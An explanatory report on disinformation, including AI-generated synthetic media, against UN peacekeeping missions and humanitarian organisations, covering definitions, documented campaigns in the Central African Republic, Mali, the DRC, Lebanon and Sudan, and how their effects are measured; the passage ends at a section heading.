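# AI-generated disinformation against peacekeeping and humanitarian missions

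## What do peacekeepers and aid workers depend on, and what counts as disinformation against them?

AI-generated disinformation against peacekeeping and humanitarian missions consists of deliberate falsehoods about UN peacekeepers, aid organisations or vaccination teams, made wholly or partly with generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request). Rumours and propaganda about foreign soldiers and doctors are much older than these tools. They matter more to these missions than to most armies or companies, because the missions can work only where local people, governments and armed groups let them. Villagers who think a clinic is full of spies will keep sick people at home, and a militia that believes the same story can close the road. In a 2025 internal survey by UN Peacekeeping, 44 per cent of personnel in the four largest missions said misinformation or disinformation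 had become more common. The survey measured staff perceptions, not the number of false claims.

### Peacekeeping: a mandate and consent

A UN peacekeeping operation is a force of soldiers, police and civilians from many countries that helps a country out of war. Its authority comes from a mandate, the UN Security Council's decision on what it is there to do. Its tasks can include monitoring a ceasefire, protecting civilians, supporting elections and disarming former fighters. UN Peacekeeping's *What we do* lists 11 current operations on three continents. Regional organisations run others. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, counted 58 operations of all kinds, with 78,633 personnel, just over half the 2016 number and the fewest in at least 25 years. They attribute the latest cuts largely to late or unpaid contributions from major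 donors, so a hostile campaign that takes credit for a mission's departure may not have caused it. Politics at the Council can also end a mission. The mandate of UNIFIL, the UN force in Lebanon, expires at the end of 2026 because of US pressure on the Council, according to The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026).

Every peacekeeping operation works under three principles: the consent of the main parties to the conflict, impartiality, and no force except in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. Consent gives a mission the freedom to move and act. Without it, the United Nations warns, peacekeepers risk becoming a party to the war. Even with national consent, a patrol may still be stopped at a local roadblock if leaders have weak control over their fighters or if armed groups answer to none of the parties that consented. Under the UN Department of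 Peace Operations' *Information Integrity in Peacekeeping Settings* (2024), its policy on handling false information, restrictions on a mission's movement can serve as a rough gauge of whether consent is weakening.

The United Nations compares an impartial peacekeeper to a referee, who favours neither team but still penalises fouls. A mission may therefore act against a party that attacks civilians, and that party has a strong incentive to portray the action as taking sides. Some missions have "robust" mandates that let them use all necessary means to protect civilians under imminent threat. Even then, commanders must use the minimum force necessary and consider how it will affect national and local consent to the mission.

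### Humanitarian aid: four principles

Humanitarian organisations have no power to penalise anyone. They include UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and they bring food, shelter and medical care to people in wars and disasters. OCHA (2023), the UN office that coordinates their work, sets out four principles:

- Humanity: address human suffering wherever it is found.
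- Neutrality: take no side in hostilities, and stay out of political, racial, religious and ideological controversies.
- Impartiality: give aid according to need alone, the most urgent cases first.
- Independence: keep aid separate from the political, economic and military aims of others.

Peacekeepers and aid workers in the same town mean different things by "impartiality." Peacekeepers mean applying the rules evenly, while aid workers mean giving aid according to need. Aid workers also claim to be neutral, which peacekeepers do not when carrying out their mandate.

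The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists people in armed conflict under the Geneva Conventions, treats neutrality as a working method. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that its staff talk to armed groups because those groups control checkpoints, roads and prisons. Staff also keep visibly apart from military operations, because a side that thought they were helping the enemy would deny them access. In May 2025 the parties to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo jointly asked the ICRC to act as intermediary. It took 1,359 disarmed Congolese soldiers and their families from Goma to Kinshasa, nearly 2,000 kilometres across an active front line. People who don't know the reasons for this method can easily mistake a delegate who meets rebels in private and says nothing in public for a rebel supporter.

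### Acceptance

Aid agencies depend for their access and safety on the consent of communities, authorities and armed groups, which they call acceptance. Security managers distinguish it from two other approaches, protection and deterrence. Protection makes staff harder to attack, for example through curfews or a rule that cars travel in pairs. Deterrence meets a threat with a counter-threat, and armed guards are the usual example. Humanitarian organisations use deterrence the least of the three. Both protection and deterrence can weaken acceptance. According to Humanitarian Outcomes' *Humanitarian security risk management* (2025), a standard manual, heavy protection can create a "bunker mentality" that cuts staff off from people who might have warned them, while an armed escort makes it harder to look neutral.

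Peacekeepers carry weapons, but there are too few of them to fight their way to every village they have to visit. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn counted 78,633 personnel across 34 countries or territories, an average of about 2,300 in each. Vaccination teams depend even more on consent, because a parent can end the visit by refusing.

The manual's scale of acceptance runs from accepted through tolerated and rejected to targeted, and many practitioners doubt that they ever reach the top. For *The Politics of Acceptance* (2026), the Global Interagency Security Forum (GISF), a network of more than 155 NGOs, interviewed 20 security and access specialists. One of them, Gurpreet Dhoot, thought that what agencies call acceptance is really tolerance: people in a crisis do not mind the agency being there for now. Another, standing outside a hospital in Yemen that bore the organisation's logo, found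 that people living nearby could not identify the organisation. GISF stresses that 20 interviews are not a survey, but only one of the organisations had a streamlined tool for assessing acceptance, a matrix that scores each local group from one to three. Most of the others relied on instinct and conversation. If few organisations measure acceptance, it will be difficult to show that a particular lie reduced it.

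Acceptance also does not stop every kind of attack, and it works poorly against armed actors who have little reason to negotiate. Violence killed 383 aid workers in 2024, the deadliest year on record, and 332 in 2025. GISF names state forces as the main source of the 2024 violence. These totals do not show how many deaths false claims contributed to. Agencies also lose acceptance for reasons that involve no falsehood, such as a donor that is a party to the war, unfair purchasing in the local market, or staff who drink or drive badly. Much of the criticism of missions is therefore true, or at least fair, and the vocabulary needs to distinguish it from disinformation.

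### The words for false and harmful information

Four terms recur in UN and Red Cross documents.

- Misinformation is false information that people share because they believe it.
- Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately, for gain or to do harm.
- Malinformation is true information that someone spreads in order to do harm, for instance an aid worker's home address, posted so that attackers can find her.
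- Hate speech attacks people for who they are: their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity.

The UN's definition of hate speech covers only speech against individuals and groups. It could therefore include abuse of a peacekeeping contingent for its nationality or religion, but not abuse of the UN as an institution.

The first three terms differ in whether a claim is true and what its spreader intends, both of which are hard to establish in a war. The UN Department of Peace Operations acknowledges that intent may be difficult to ascertain, and adds that a true claim can still do damage. The UN department counts something as disinformation only if its spreader means to do serious harm, whereas under the definition in the ICRC's *Harmful information*, seeking a specific gain, such as money, is enough. A website that invents a scandal about a charity to sell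 advertising is therefore spreading disinformation by the ICRC's definition but arguably not by the UN's. The wider definition suits this subject better because a clinic can lose its patients whatever the spreader's motive.

Partly because sorting by type is so difficult, the Red Cross movement prefers the umbrella term "harmful information", which it judges by effect. The *World Disasters Report 2026* from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) defines this as any information that could cause or contribute to harm to a person or an "entity", such as an organisation. Joelle Rizk, a digital risks adviser at the ICRC, gives further reasons to focus on harm. In a polarised conflict, one side's disinformation is often the other side's sincere belief, so an organisation that rules on truth gets drawn into the dispute, and a campaign to "combat" false beliefs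 may harden them. Similarly, falsity alone does not make speech unlawful, and international law applies to false speech mainly because of what it incites, threatens or obstructs.

This approach is broad: read literally, a definition that covers harm to an "entity" would include an accurate newspaper story that drives away an aid agency's donors. Rizk acknowledges that the concept has no internationally agreed definition. The ICRC adds that criticism of humanitarian organisations can be legitimate and is not necessarily harmful. This proviso is needed because a standard based only on effects would count all effective criticism as a threat.

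### Three cases

A mother who tells her neighbour that a vaccine will make their daughters infertile, and believes it, is spreading misinformation. If the neighbour then keeps her daughter away from the vaccinators, the claim is also harmful information, whatever the mother intended. Until somebody checks the claim, "rumour" is the fairer word, since the IFRC uses it for unverified information that may turn out to be true. The label applies to each act of sharing, so whoever invented the story to discredit the vaccinators was spreading disinformation, even though the mother who repeats it in good faith is not.

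Suppose a contractor pays people to run a few hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and report that peacekeepers are arming rebels. The contractor knows the story is false, so this is disinformation. The accounts also form an inauthentic network, because they hide who runs them and act together to look like independent people. Observers often confuse these two findings. The IFRC notes that coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends on concealment and coordination, whatever the messages contain. A paid network can spread a true story, so somebody still has to check the claim even after the accounts are shown to be fake.

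In the last case, a journalist accurately reports that peacekeepers sexually abused women in the district where they were posted. The report may damage the mission more than either of the other stories. Residents may throw stones at patrols, and the government may ask whether the force should stay. The report is still legitimate criticism. It is true, so it is neither misinformation nor disinformation, and it is not malinformation because the purpose of reporting a crime is to stop it and hold someone responsible. An official who called the report disinformation would be making a false claim and harming the victims. People would also be less likely to believe the mission's next denial, even if it were true.

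UN doctrine is consistent with this on paper. UN Peacekeeping says missions are still trying to improve their conduct, including in preventing sexual exploitation and abuse, and calls legitimate criticism crucial to accountability. The UN Department of Peace Operations tells missions to acknowledge errors with humility, especially over misconduct, and warns that confusing criticism or negative sentiment with disinformation endangers freedom of expression. But a mission's own staff make the first judgement about what others say of them, and some of the terms they apply are vague. UN Peacekeeping does not count intentionally spread "misleading" stories as fair criticism, and almost any hostile account will seem misleading to the people it describes.

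An opinion, such as "the mission has failed us and should leave", is not a factual claim and so cannot be disinformation. If a hostile network spreads a true report of abuse through fake accounts, the network deserves exposure, but the abuse still needs an investigation. If the network adds forty invented victims to two real ones, only the claims about the invented victims are disinformation.

### Generative AI, deepfakes and false captions

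A generative AI model learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text, pictures or recordings, such as which words tend to follow which or how the pixels of a face fit together. When a user types a request, the model uses those patterns to produce something new. The result can be fluent text with no factual basis or a convincing photograph of an event that never happened.

Synthetic media means images, audio and video that generative AI has made or altered. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) excludes routine corrections of colour or noise that do not change the meaning. A deepfake, in the strict sense, is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as a recording in which the cloned voice of a mission's commander admits to an arms delivery. The IFRC uses the word more loosely,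 for any realistic AI-made scene that never took place. The strict sense is more useful here because it separates fakes that the person shown can publicly deny, such as the commander's recording, from those that show no real person who could do so, such as an invented video of nameless blue helmets unloading rifles.

A real video with a false caption is a different kind of deception from a synthetic video. Peacekeepers often help to disarm former fighters, so genuine footage exists of soldiers in blue helmets handling piles of rifles. Someone can post such a clip with the words "UN delivers weapons to rebels" without using AI or altering the picture. The IFRC calls taking true material out of its setting "decontextualization", and uses "cheapfake" for misleading media made with simple, low-cost tools. To expose the false caption, an investigator looks for the original clip and establishes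 where and when it was filmed. Software that searches for traces of AI would not help, because it would correctly classify the footage as real. A wholly synthetic video has no original event to find, so it needs different checks. AI can also be used with real footage, for example to write the false caption or translate it into ten languages.

AI-generated content can be truthful. A clearly labelled AI cartoon that explains how to reach a clinic, for example, deceives nobody. Since 1 June 2026, the UN Department of Peace Operations has nevertheless barred its personnel from making or sharing lifelike AI images, video or voices in their official work, except for clearly labelled training material that stays inside the UN. Staff who are unsure whether a picture counts as lifelike must consider whether someone in the host country, who may have seen little AI-generated content, could reasonably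 mistake it for a real recording.

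## What has been falsely said of UN peacekeepers, by whom, and what followed?

Researchers and UN officials have described campaigns against four missions in particular: MINUSCA in the Central African Republic (CAR), MINUSMA in Mali, MONUSCO in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and UNIFIL in Lebanon. All but MINUSMA still operate in early December 2026. The Security Council ended MINUSMA in June 2023 at the Malian government's request and required it to withdraw by 1 January 2024, according to Global Issues' *Building a digital army* (2023). The Council has renewed MINUSCA until 15 November 2027 but cut its troop ceiling by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). MONUSCO's mandate comes up for renewal each December, and UNIFIL's ends within weeks.

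*Disinformation against UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Trithart 2022), a study for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, compares the campaigns against the three African missions. It draws on existing research and interviews with more than twenty people, including mission staff, local fact-checkers and media NGOs. This evidence can establish which claims circulated and whom well-informed people suspected, but not how many residents heard or believed them.

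Peacekeepers in all three countries faced similar accusations of selling weapons to armed groups, working with rebels or jihadists, and plundering natural resources. Some posts included forged letters attributed to mission leaders, and others used real photos or videos with false captions. Trithart left out the large mission in South Sudan, where he judged the campaigns smaller and less coordinated.

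### MINUSCA in the Central African Republic

In early 2020 an online campaign falsely accused four MINUSCA employees of trafficking weapons to armed groups. Posts called them "genocidal mercenaries" and urged violence against the mission. In a report released that July, a UN Panel of Experts attributed the campaign to individuals close to the government of the Central African Republic (United Nations, 2020). Citing the same report, Trithart adds that an adviser to the foreign ministry helped coordinate the campaign and that officials gave it legitimacy by meeting several of its leaders. Few attributions in this field are as specific, and this one implicates people close to the government whose consent the mission needs.

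The accusation continued after that campaign ended. In September 2022 an online news outlet published a false story that government forces had intercepted military equipment on its way from MINUSCA to armed groups. The story is one of three examples in ReliefWeb's *Disinformation Is a Growing Threat for UN Peacekeepers*, a short article that Trithart wrote after the study.

Russia's part took longer to document. Online falsehoods about MINUSCA multiplied as fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, arrived in the country. Trithart dates this to 2018 in the study and to 2019 in the article, so the timing is weak evidence of Russian involvement. Researchers whose work he reviewed found stronger evidence by tracing much of the material to local media outlets and civil society groups with financial ties to Russia.

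*In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* (Peruchon, 2024) reports the testimony of Ephrem Yalike, a journalist who worked for a Russian handler in Bangui, the capital, from November 2019 until 2022. The handler, "Micha", offered him 30,000 CFA francs (about €45) for each favourable article, at a time when local journalists earned about 75,000 francs a month. Yalike also passed unsigned propaganda to other newspapers and paid 10,000 francs to each journalist who ran a piece. He recruited "experts" to defend the government and its Russian allies on Lengo Songo, a radio station that Russian agents had set up in 2018. Barely a tenth of the population has internet access and almost two-thirds cannot read, so radio reaches many people whom Facebook does not.

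Yalike also explained how the network staged protests against the peacekeepers. A spotter signalled when a MINUSCA vehicle appeared, and young people ran into the road to demonstrate, for 2,000 francs (€3) each. Fake Facebook accounts then spread the pictures. In August 2021 residents of Mbaïki, a town 100 kilometres from Bangui, held up signs reading "Stop MINUSCA", and the press reported that demonstrations against the mission's passivity were multiplying. The deception lay in presenting a hired crowd as a spontaneous one. The charge of passivity is an opinion, which a paid demonstrator may sincerely hold.

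Yalike kept a hard drive with dozens of his articles and his messages from his handlers, so the account of his own work is well supported. His statement that these protests "never" came from the will of the people is less well supported, because one participant could hardly know that about every protest. *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic* also describes staged demonstrations, but it does not corroborate his account, because its publisher, the whistleblower-protection group PPLAAF, helped him to flee and relies on his testimony. The evidence about the fake accounts is weaker still. Two Central African journalists told Peruchon that the office behind the accounts had links to the presidency.

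Leaked documents later confirmed part of this account. In *Propaganda Machine*, Peruchon and Layan (2026) analysed 1,431 pages from the Russian influence network once controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's late founder. European security sources told their team that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was directly supervising the network by the end of 2023. In a 2023 document, the network asked the SVR to "infiltrate an agent of Russian influence into the leadership of MINUSCA". This is strong evidence of intent, but *Propaganda Machine* reports no sign that an agent got in. The leaked accounts for May 2024 include a budget of nearly $100,000, partly spent on running Lengo Songo, which had dismissed the 2024 investigation as "false allegations".

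Peruchon and Layan warn that the network's staff praised their own exploits, took credit for other people's work and played down failures. The files are therefore much better evidence of who paid for a campaign than of what it achieved.

People other than paid agents also spread the claims. *How Strategic Information Operations Affect Peacekeeping*, a study of two operations against MINUSCA on Facebook, found state actors, influencers and ordinary users interacting with one another.

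### MINUSMA in Mali

On 9 December 2021 Fofana, a supporter of Russian influence, posted a three-and-a-half-minute video of a white helicopter landing in a field. A man gets out and unloads bags for a group of waiting youths while a voice narrates in Bambara, a widely spoken Malian language. Fofana claimed that the clip showed UN peacekeepers "supplying and moving the terrorists by helicopter". ADF Magazine's *Keeping the Peace Ensuring the Truth* (2023) rejects the claim. The US military's Africa Command, which has its own dispute with Russia in the region, publishes the magazine, but Trithart also classes the claim as false. A member of the National Transitional Council, Mali's interim legislature, was among those who shared the video.

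Wagner fighters arrived in Mali in 2021, and hostile posts increased sharply at about the same time. As in CAR, researchers traced many of the posts to local groups with Russian funding. There were also deceptive French-backed campaigns in both countries, sometimes against the Russian ones, but Trithart found that only the Russian-backed campaigns targeted the UN. He suggests that when French troops began to leave Mali, campaigns that had attacked France may have shifted to MINUSMA.

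He also calls the Malian government a major source of disinformation, including against the mission. He bases this on interviews with an embassy official and a former civilian peacekeeping official, which is weaker support than the Panel of Experts provided in CAR.

Not all of the hostile material in Mali was false. UN officials told Trithart that Facebook posts about MINUSMA tended towards propaganda, while posts about MINUSCA more often contained deliberate lies. Falsehoods about MINUSMA nevertheless grew in number and intensity during 2022, and included accusations that peacekeepers themselves had attacked civilians. One UN official said that people in some villages had become afraid of patrols, at least partly because of the story that the mission was working with terrorists.

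According to UN Peacekeeping, false and misleading stories surged again as MINUSMA withdrew from Mali in 2023, and stirred up hostility towards its personnel. The stories did not necessarily cause the mission's departure, since Mali's rulers had quarrelled with it for other reasons and could withdraw their consent regardless of public opinion.

### MONUSCO in the DRC

Rumours about MONUSCO usually link it to Rwanda. False claims about the peacekeepers surged soon after M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, returned to war in the eastern DRC in 2022. Early that November, Facebook and WhatsApp users spread a story that MONUSCO had transported a group of M23 fighters. Other false claims were that the mission was selling weapons to armed groups, helping Rwandan troops or exploiting the country's minerals. Earlier waves of false claims followed the killing of the Italian ambassador in 2021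 and the downing of a UN helicopter in 2022.

Nobody has traced these claims to a single organiser. They come from across the political spectrum, and they come from people with political or economic interests in the areas where the peacekeepers work more often than in CAR or Mali. Trithart found little evidence of Russian involvement. Some UN officials told him they suspected coordination from abroad because they thought the material had become too sophisticated to be spontaneous, but its sophistication shows only that someone put effort into it.

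### Why people listened

Peacekeepers have done some of the things their enemies accuse them of. Trithart lists sexual exploitation and abuse of local people, and smuggling of natural resources, among the real misconduct that makes false accusations more believable. Meta, Facebook's owner, faced this problem when it wrote a misinformation policy for the DRC. It did not consult MONUSCO, and a social media company official told Trithart that past misconduct made it harder to assume accusations against the mission were false.

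The missions' failure to stop the violence did wider damage. After decades of foreign intervention, many people in all three countries still lived near armed groups and were angry with the soldiers meant to protect them. A rumour that peacekeepers are secretly helping the rebels would explain why such a well-equipped force has not defeated the rebels. MONUSCO also supports the Congolese army, so residents can think the mission has taken a side without having been deceived.

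Reliable news is scarce as well. In a 2018 survey that Trithart cites, 63 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men in Mopti, in central Mali, had no access to any news media, compared with 16 and 7 per cent in the capital, Bamako. Another study found that listeners in the eastern DRC kept tuning in to radio stations they distrusted because they needed some guide to the fighting. In January 2022 only about 10 per cent of people in Mali used social media, 5 per cent in the DRC and 3 per cent in CAR. These users included many of the most powerful people in each country, and their stories spread by radio and word of mouth. People may find a claim harder to doubt when they hear it from a relative or a religious leader than when they see the original post.

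### Three episodes, 2022–2025

The anger in the eastern DRC led to protests against MONUSCO that turned violent in July 2022, and both civilians and peacekeepers died. On the last weekend of the month, UN troops opened fire at a border post and killed two Congolese, which angered the public further. The mission immobilised around 400 vehicles because of the danger, according to UN Peacekeeping, and the unrest severely disrupted its operations.

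Félix Tshisekedi, the Congolese president, denounced a disinformation campaign, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also pointed to hostile falsehoods. Trithart instead attributes the protests mainly to anger at the mission's failure to protect civilians, though he accepts that disinformation may have contributed. UN Peacekeeping reports only that "increased negative sentiment" coincided with the protests. The rumour about transporting M23 fighters cannot have contributed, because it began to circulate more than three months later.

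In December 2022, an attack at Aqibiyah in southern Lebanon killed one UNIFIL peacekeeper and injured three others. UN Peacekeeping states that a disinformation campaign preceded the attack, but does not say who was behind it or what they claimed. Attribution is therefore weaker for UNIFIL than for any of the African missions. It is also unclear whether the campaign led to the attack. It may have motivated the attackers, or the same hostility may have produced both the campaign and the attack.

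The third episode followed M23's January 2025 offensive, in which the group captured Goma, the largest city in the eastern DRC. During the online disinformation campaign after the offensive, women serving with MONUSCO received threats of rape and other sexual violence. Miyashita and Sundelin, who work for the UN Department of Peace Operations, write in *Weapons of war* that the threats affected the women's safety and freedom of movement and made it harder for them to help restore security. They do not say who made the threats. Some of the false claims in this war involved synthetic media.

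Bintou Keita, then head of MONUSCO, told reporters in February 2025 that M23's occupation had "severely constrained" the mission's ability to protect civilians, and that false information about the peacekeepers' role had made this worse (Global Issues, *DR Congo crisis*). The mission was then sheltering 1,400 people at high risk in its posts, many of them women and children, a situation Keita called unsustainable.

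### What studies and staff surveys measure

*The Effectiveness of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2024), a later study of the missions in the DRC and CAR, found that targeted campaigns hinder missions in carrying out their mandates and harm the communities they are there to protect. NORCAP, a Norwegian aid organisation, produced the study with the Effectiveness of Peace Operations Network (EPON), a group of researchers, and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. The study covers hate speech and malinformation as well as falsehoods, so its overall finding does not isolate the effect of false claims.

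In early 2022, the UN surveyed its personnel across all missions. Forty-three per cent called misinformation and disinformation against peacekeepers common or very common, and 26 per cent called it rare or very rare. Forty-one per cent said it critically or severely impeded their mandate. Forty-five per cent said it critically or severely affected their safety, while about a quarter thought its effect on safety was minor or nonexistent.

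Miyashita and Sundelin report that by 2025, 68 per cent of respondents saw a moderate to severe effect on their work and 76 per cent on their safety. These figures are much higher than those from 2022, but the two sets cannot show a trend because only the 2025 figures include answers of "moderate". Asked directly about change in the 2025 survey, a minority of respondents in the four largest missions (44 per cent) said they had seen an increase.

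These figures all measure perceptions, and respondents may have had different things in mind. UN officials told Trithart that some colleagues carefully separate disinformation from genuine opinion, while others apply the word to any negative sentiment about the UN. A soldier who has faced an angry crowd can accurately report feeling unsafe without knowing whether a lie brought the crowd there. The missions are also not neutral judges of the threat. *How Strategic Information Operations Affect Peacekeeping* traces how concern about these campaigns has influenced the missions' self-image, resources and coalitions.

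## What has been falsely said of aid organisations?

Hostile posts often accuse peacekeepers of arming rebels or plundering minerals. They accuse aid organisations of the same things, and of others such as stealing donations and poisoning food. Most of the claims against aid organisations attack one of four beliefs that an agency's acceptance depends on: that it takes no side, that it handles money honestly, that it means no harm, and that the people who wear its emblem really work for it.

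### Neutrality: "they work for the enemy"

In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion, social media users accused the ICRC of helping Russia to deport Ukrainians. Its president, Peter Maurer, had just met the Russian foreign minister in Moscow. The ICRC denied taking part in any forced evacuation and described the accusations as a deliberate attempt to discredit it. But the ICRC was interested in opening an office in Rostov-on-Don, a Russian city near the border, and Ukrainians could object to that without saying anything false.

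After Hamas took hostages into Gaza in October 2023, people in Israel accused the ICRC of refusing to visit them. The ICRC cannot visit captives without their captors' agreement, which it did not get. The claim that it chose to stay away was false, though critics could fairly argue that it should have pressed harder or more publicly.

### Honesty: "they steal the money"

The "cash-in-trunks" video, which links the ICRC to trunks full of money, has resurfaced repeatedly in different countries since 2011 despite consistent denials from the ICRC, according to the IFRC. A denial issued in one country probably has little effect on people who first see the clip years later in another.

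Such accusations also appear in rich countries at peace. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, false posts claimed that the Spanish Red Cross was diverting aid to migrants, and the IFRC (2026) reports that they fuelled xenophobic attacks on volunteers. The New Zealand Red Cross faced false accusations of fraud after Cyclone Gabrielle in 2023. In 2024, when wildfires destroyed about 30 per cent of the homes in Jasper, a Canadian mountain town, a campaign falsely claimed that the Canadian Red Cross was absent and that donations would not reach the town. These accounts come from the Red Cross movement, which knows its own finances but is not an independent source on accusations against it.

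### Intent: "the food is poisoned"

In South Sudan, a rumour spread that humanitarian agencies were handing out poisoned food. According to the IFRC, people avoided the aid, local Red Cross staff received threats, and operations stopped for a time. The rumour deterred hungry people from accepting food, whereas stories about stolen money mainly discourage donors. The IFRC calls the story a rumour and identifies no organiser, so there is no basis for treating it as a campaign.

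### Identity: "they are not really the Red Cross"

In war, the red cross and red crescent mark people and vehicles that fighters must not attack. Impostors can misuse these emblems online. The IFRC describes anonymously run Facebook pages whose names suggested a link to the Red Cross movement. They displayed the emblem, copied the movement's language and published supposed inside information about corruption and feuds among its leaders. Much of it was based on partial documents or documents taken out of context. The pages were deceptive because they implied an affiliation and distorted evidence. Anonymous criticism is not deceptive in itself, since some real whistleblowers need anonymity.

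The opposite accusation is that genuine staff are impostors. On 16 June 2026 armed men killed two Red Cross volunteers in Kakumba, a village in the eastern DRC. The volunteers were wearing the emblem and were on their way to supervise work on a water supply. Insecurity Insight, a group that tracks violence against aid workers and online talk about them, found 16 public comments on the killing for its briefing *Killing of Two Red Cross Volunteers in Kakumba, South Kivu* (2026). Without offering evidence, four denied or questioned that the victims were genuine, neutral volunteers, and two of those four claimed they were M23 rebels in Red Cross clothing.

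Four comments show very little about local opinion, but similar accusations were circulating elsewhere in the province. Later that month, media outlets reported an allegation that M23 and its allies were using donated ambulances in Minembwe to carry drones and military equipment. One commenter called on the Congolese air force to destroy the ambulances. Using ambulances this way would be a serious violation of the laws of war, so someone needs to investigate the allegation before anyone calls it false.

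### Sudan: accusations from both armies

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. The army holds the north, the east and the capital, Khartoum, while the RSF controls most of Darfur. International agencies struggle to reach the worst-affected areas, so they increasingly support local groups. The best known are the Emergency Response Rooms, networks of neighbourhood volunteers who run communal kitchens and deliver food and medicine.

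*Information Manipulation in Sudan*, a Thomson Foundation study funded by the British government, reports that both sides call aid workers, Emergency Response Rooms and international NGOs "spies" or "collaborators" with the other side. Both sides also use synthetic media, though text alone is enough to make these accusations.

The usual claim among army supporters is that aid agencies help the RSF. Insecurity Insight's *Unsafe on the ground, Unsafe online* (2024) found it in a set of nearly 1,000 Facebook comments from April and May 2024, along with the claim that aid organisations were fuelling the war. Insecurity Insight's *Why Lie?* (2026), which covers 1–17 July, found the accusation still circulating in four posts on X, which alleged that UN vehicles or personnel were fighting alongside the RSF. Three came from one media account whose owners and funders are unclear. Those three reached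 only 1,398 users and drew no comments, and the fourth reached four people.

The RSF and its allies have acted on the reverse accusation, that aid workers help the army. In Sudan Tribune's *Sudan camp spokesman says RSF allies arrested 40 aid workers in Darfur* (2025), a spokesman for the Zamzam displacement camp says that an RSF-allied militia accused the workers of this and seized them, along with about 50 civilians, during an evacuation near El Fasher.

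The two sides' rules make it almost impossible for aid organisations to avoid the charge of collaboration. The RSF's relief agency issues permits to international organisations in the areas it controls. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan warns aid groups against dealing with RSF relief agency* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the army-led government called cooperation with that agency a violation of national sovereignty. The government also told aid organisations that registering with another RSF body would mean supporting "parallel entities" to the state, according to the Sudan Tribune. *Analysis of humanitarian access in the Darfur and Kordofan regions* (2026), by the humanitarian research group ACAPS, finds that the competing requirements complicate aid. An organisation that registers with the RSF to feed people in Darfur has dealt with the RSF, but it is false to claim that it has therefore joined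 the RSF's side.

The volunteers face the greatest danger. The Thomson Foundation's most serious case is a drone strike on a communal kitchen in Shambat, in greater Khartoum, that killed six volunteers and three children. Less than 48 hours earlier, a Facebook post had accused volunteers there of collaborating with the RSF. The account comes from a person who works closely with the Emergency Response Rooms. The Thomson Foundation variously describes the person who posted the accusation as an influencer aligned with the army and as an army officer. The difference matters because an officer might have known about a planned strike or helped to order it.

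Other attacks and arrests have no such link to a particular post:

- In October 2024 the Aid Worker Security Database (2024) recorded the deaths of four kitchen workers in 30 days.
- In South Kordofan, Ayin's *Authorities Detain Aid Volunteers, Block Agencies As Conflict Intensifies* lists 20 arrests in four places within a few weeks. Security forces kept watching those they released and barred some from leaving their areas.
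- An attack on a World Food Programme (WFP) convoy in North Darfur in June 2025 killed five staff members, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026).
- At the end of August 2026, the UN was still demanding the release of aid workers held by armed groups, as reported in Sudan Tribune's *UN demands release of aid workers held in Sudan* (2026).

Suspicion and false reports also affect aid organisations' funding and take up their time. Sudanese NGOs came under pressure to hand over sensitive operational and financial information about the Emergency Response Rooms. This contributed to the suspension of funding, according to a civil society assessment published on Capacity4dev, a European Commission website. The Sudanese American Physicians Association has had to plan responses to emergencies that turned out to be false WhatsApp reports.

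*Sudan's information war* (2025), a study by CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises, concludes that false stories have got civilians killed, blocked aid and served as an excuse for attacking aid workers. In one of its fatal cases, recounted by ACAPS (2025), civilians in El Fasher and Zamzam died trying to flee after receiving misleading information about safe evacuation routes. That case did not involve an accusation against an agency. False claims about who qualifies for aid, or whether it has stopped, can also keep people from help without criticising the organisation that provides it.

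### The Sahel and the DRC

Insecurity Insight has monitored public posts about aid in several countries for more than a year. Its analysts choose posts by keyword and focus on those with the most comments. They cannot see private groups or encrypted messages, and they usually do not know where commenters live. The results therefore show which accusations are circulating, but not what share of the population believes them.

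In Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, the hostility is directed mainly at the UN as a political body. Insecurity Insight's *And what does the UN say about Venezuela?* (2026) covers 704 posts and 3,388 comments from 12 January to 8 February 2026. Of 1,153 negative comments, 1,097 were about the UN itself and only 23 were about international NGOs. Four posts about the UN's criticism of Burkina Faso for dissolving political parties drew 2,034 comments, 60 per cent of the total, so one event dominates the sample. The exact proportions are unreliable because the briefing also lists about 96 per cent of those 2,034 comments as negative, which is more than its total of 1,153 negative comments.

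Many of these comments express opinions about sovereignty or double standards. Others make factual accusations, above all that the UN finances or protects terrorists. Gulf donors attract the same suspicion. When Qatar Charity gave out tricycles, sewing machines and solar lamps in Burkina Faso, 16 per cent of 130 comments were negative, and some hinted that the charity supported terrorists. Posts about aid officials meeting ministers drew only 14 negative comments. The pictures often showed officials in military uniform, which may discourage open criticism, so the low number does not necessarily mean that people approved.

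Congolese users more often accuse aid agencies of exploiting minerals or working with armed groups. Insecurity Insight's *The Humanitarian Space on Social Media* (2025) draws on 962 posts and 11,424 comments from February to October 2025. After the United States froze funding for USAID, its aid agency, 57 per cent of 122 posts on X were clearly negative about USAID or the aid sector. An influencer known for ties to Russia claimed that USAID funded Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and accounts in the DRC shared the claim. Another user called for a manhunt for people linked to USAID.

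A later sample, from 1 May to 13 June 2026, was less hostile. Insecurity Insight (2026) classed 14 per cent of 1,746 comments as critical, 19 per cent as positive and the rest as neutral. The topics differed from those of 2025, so the two samples cannot show whether hostility has declined.

### Campaigns, rumours and complaints

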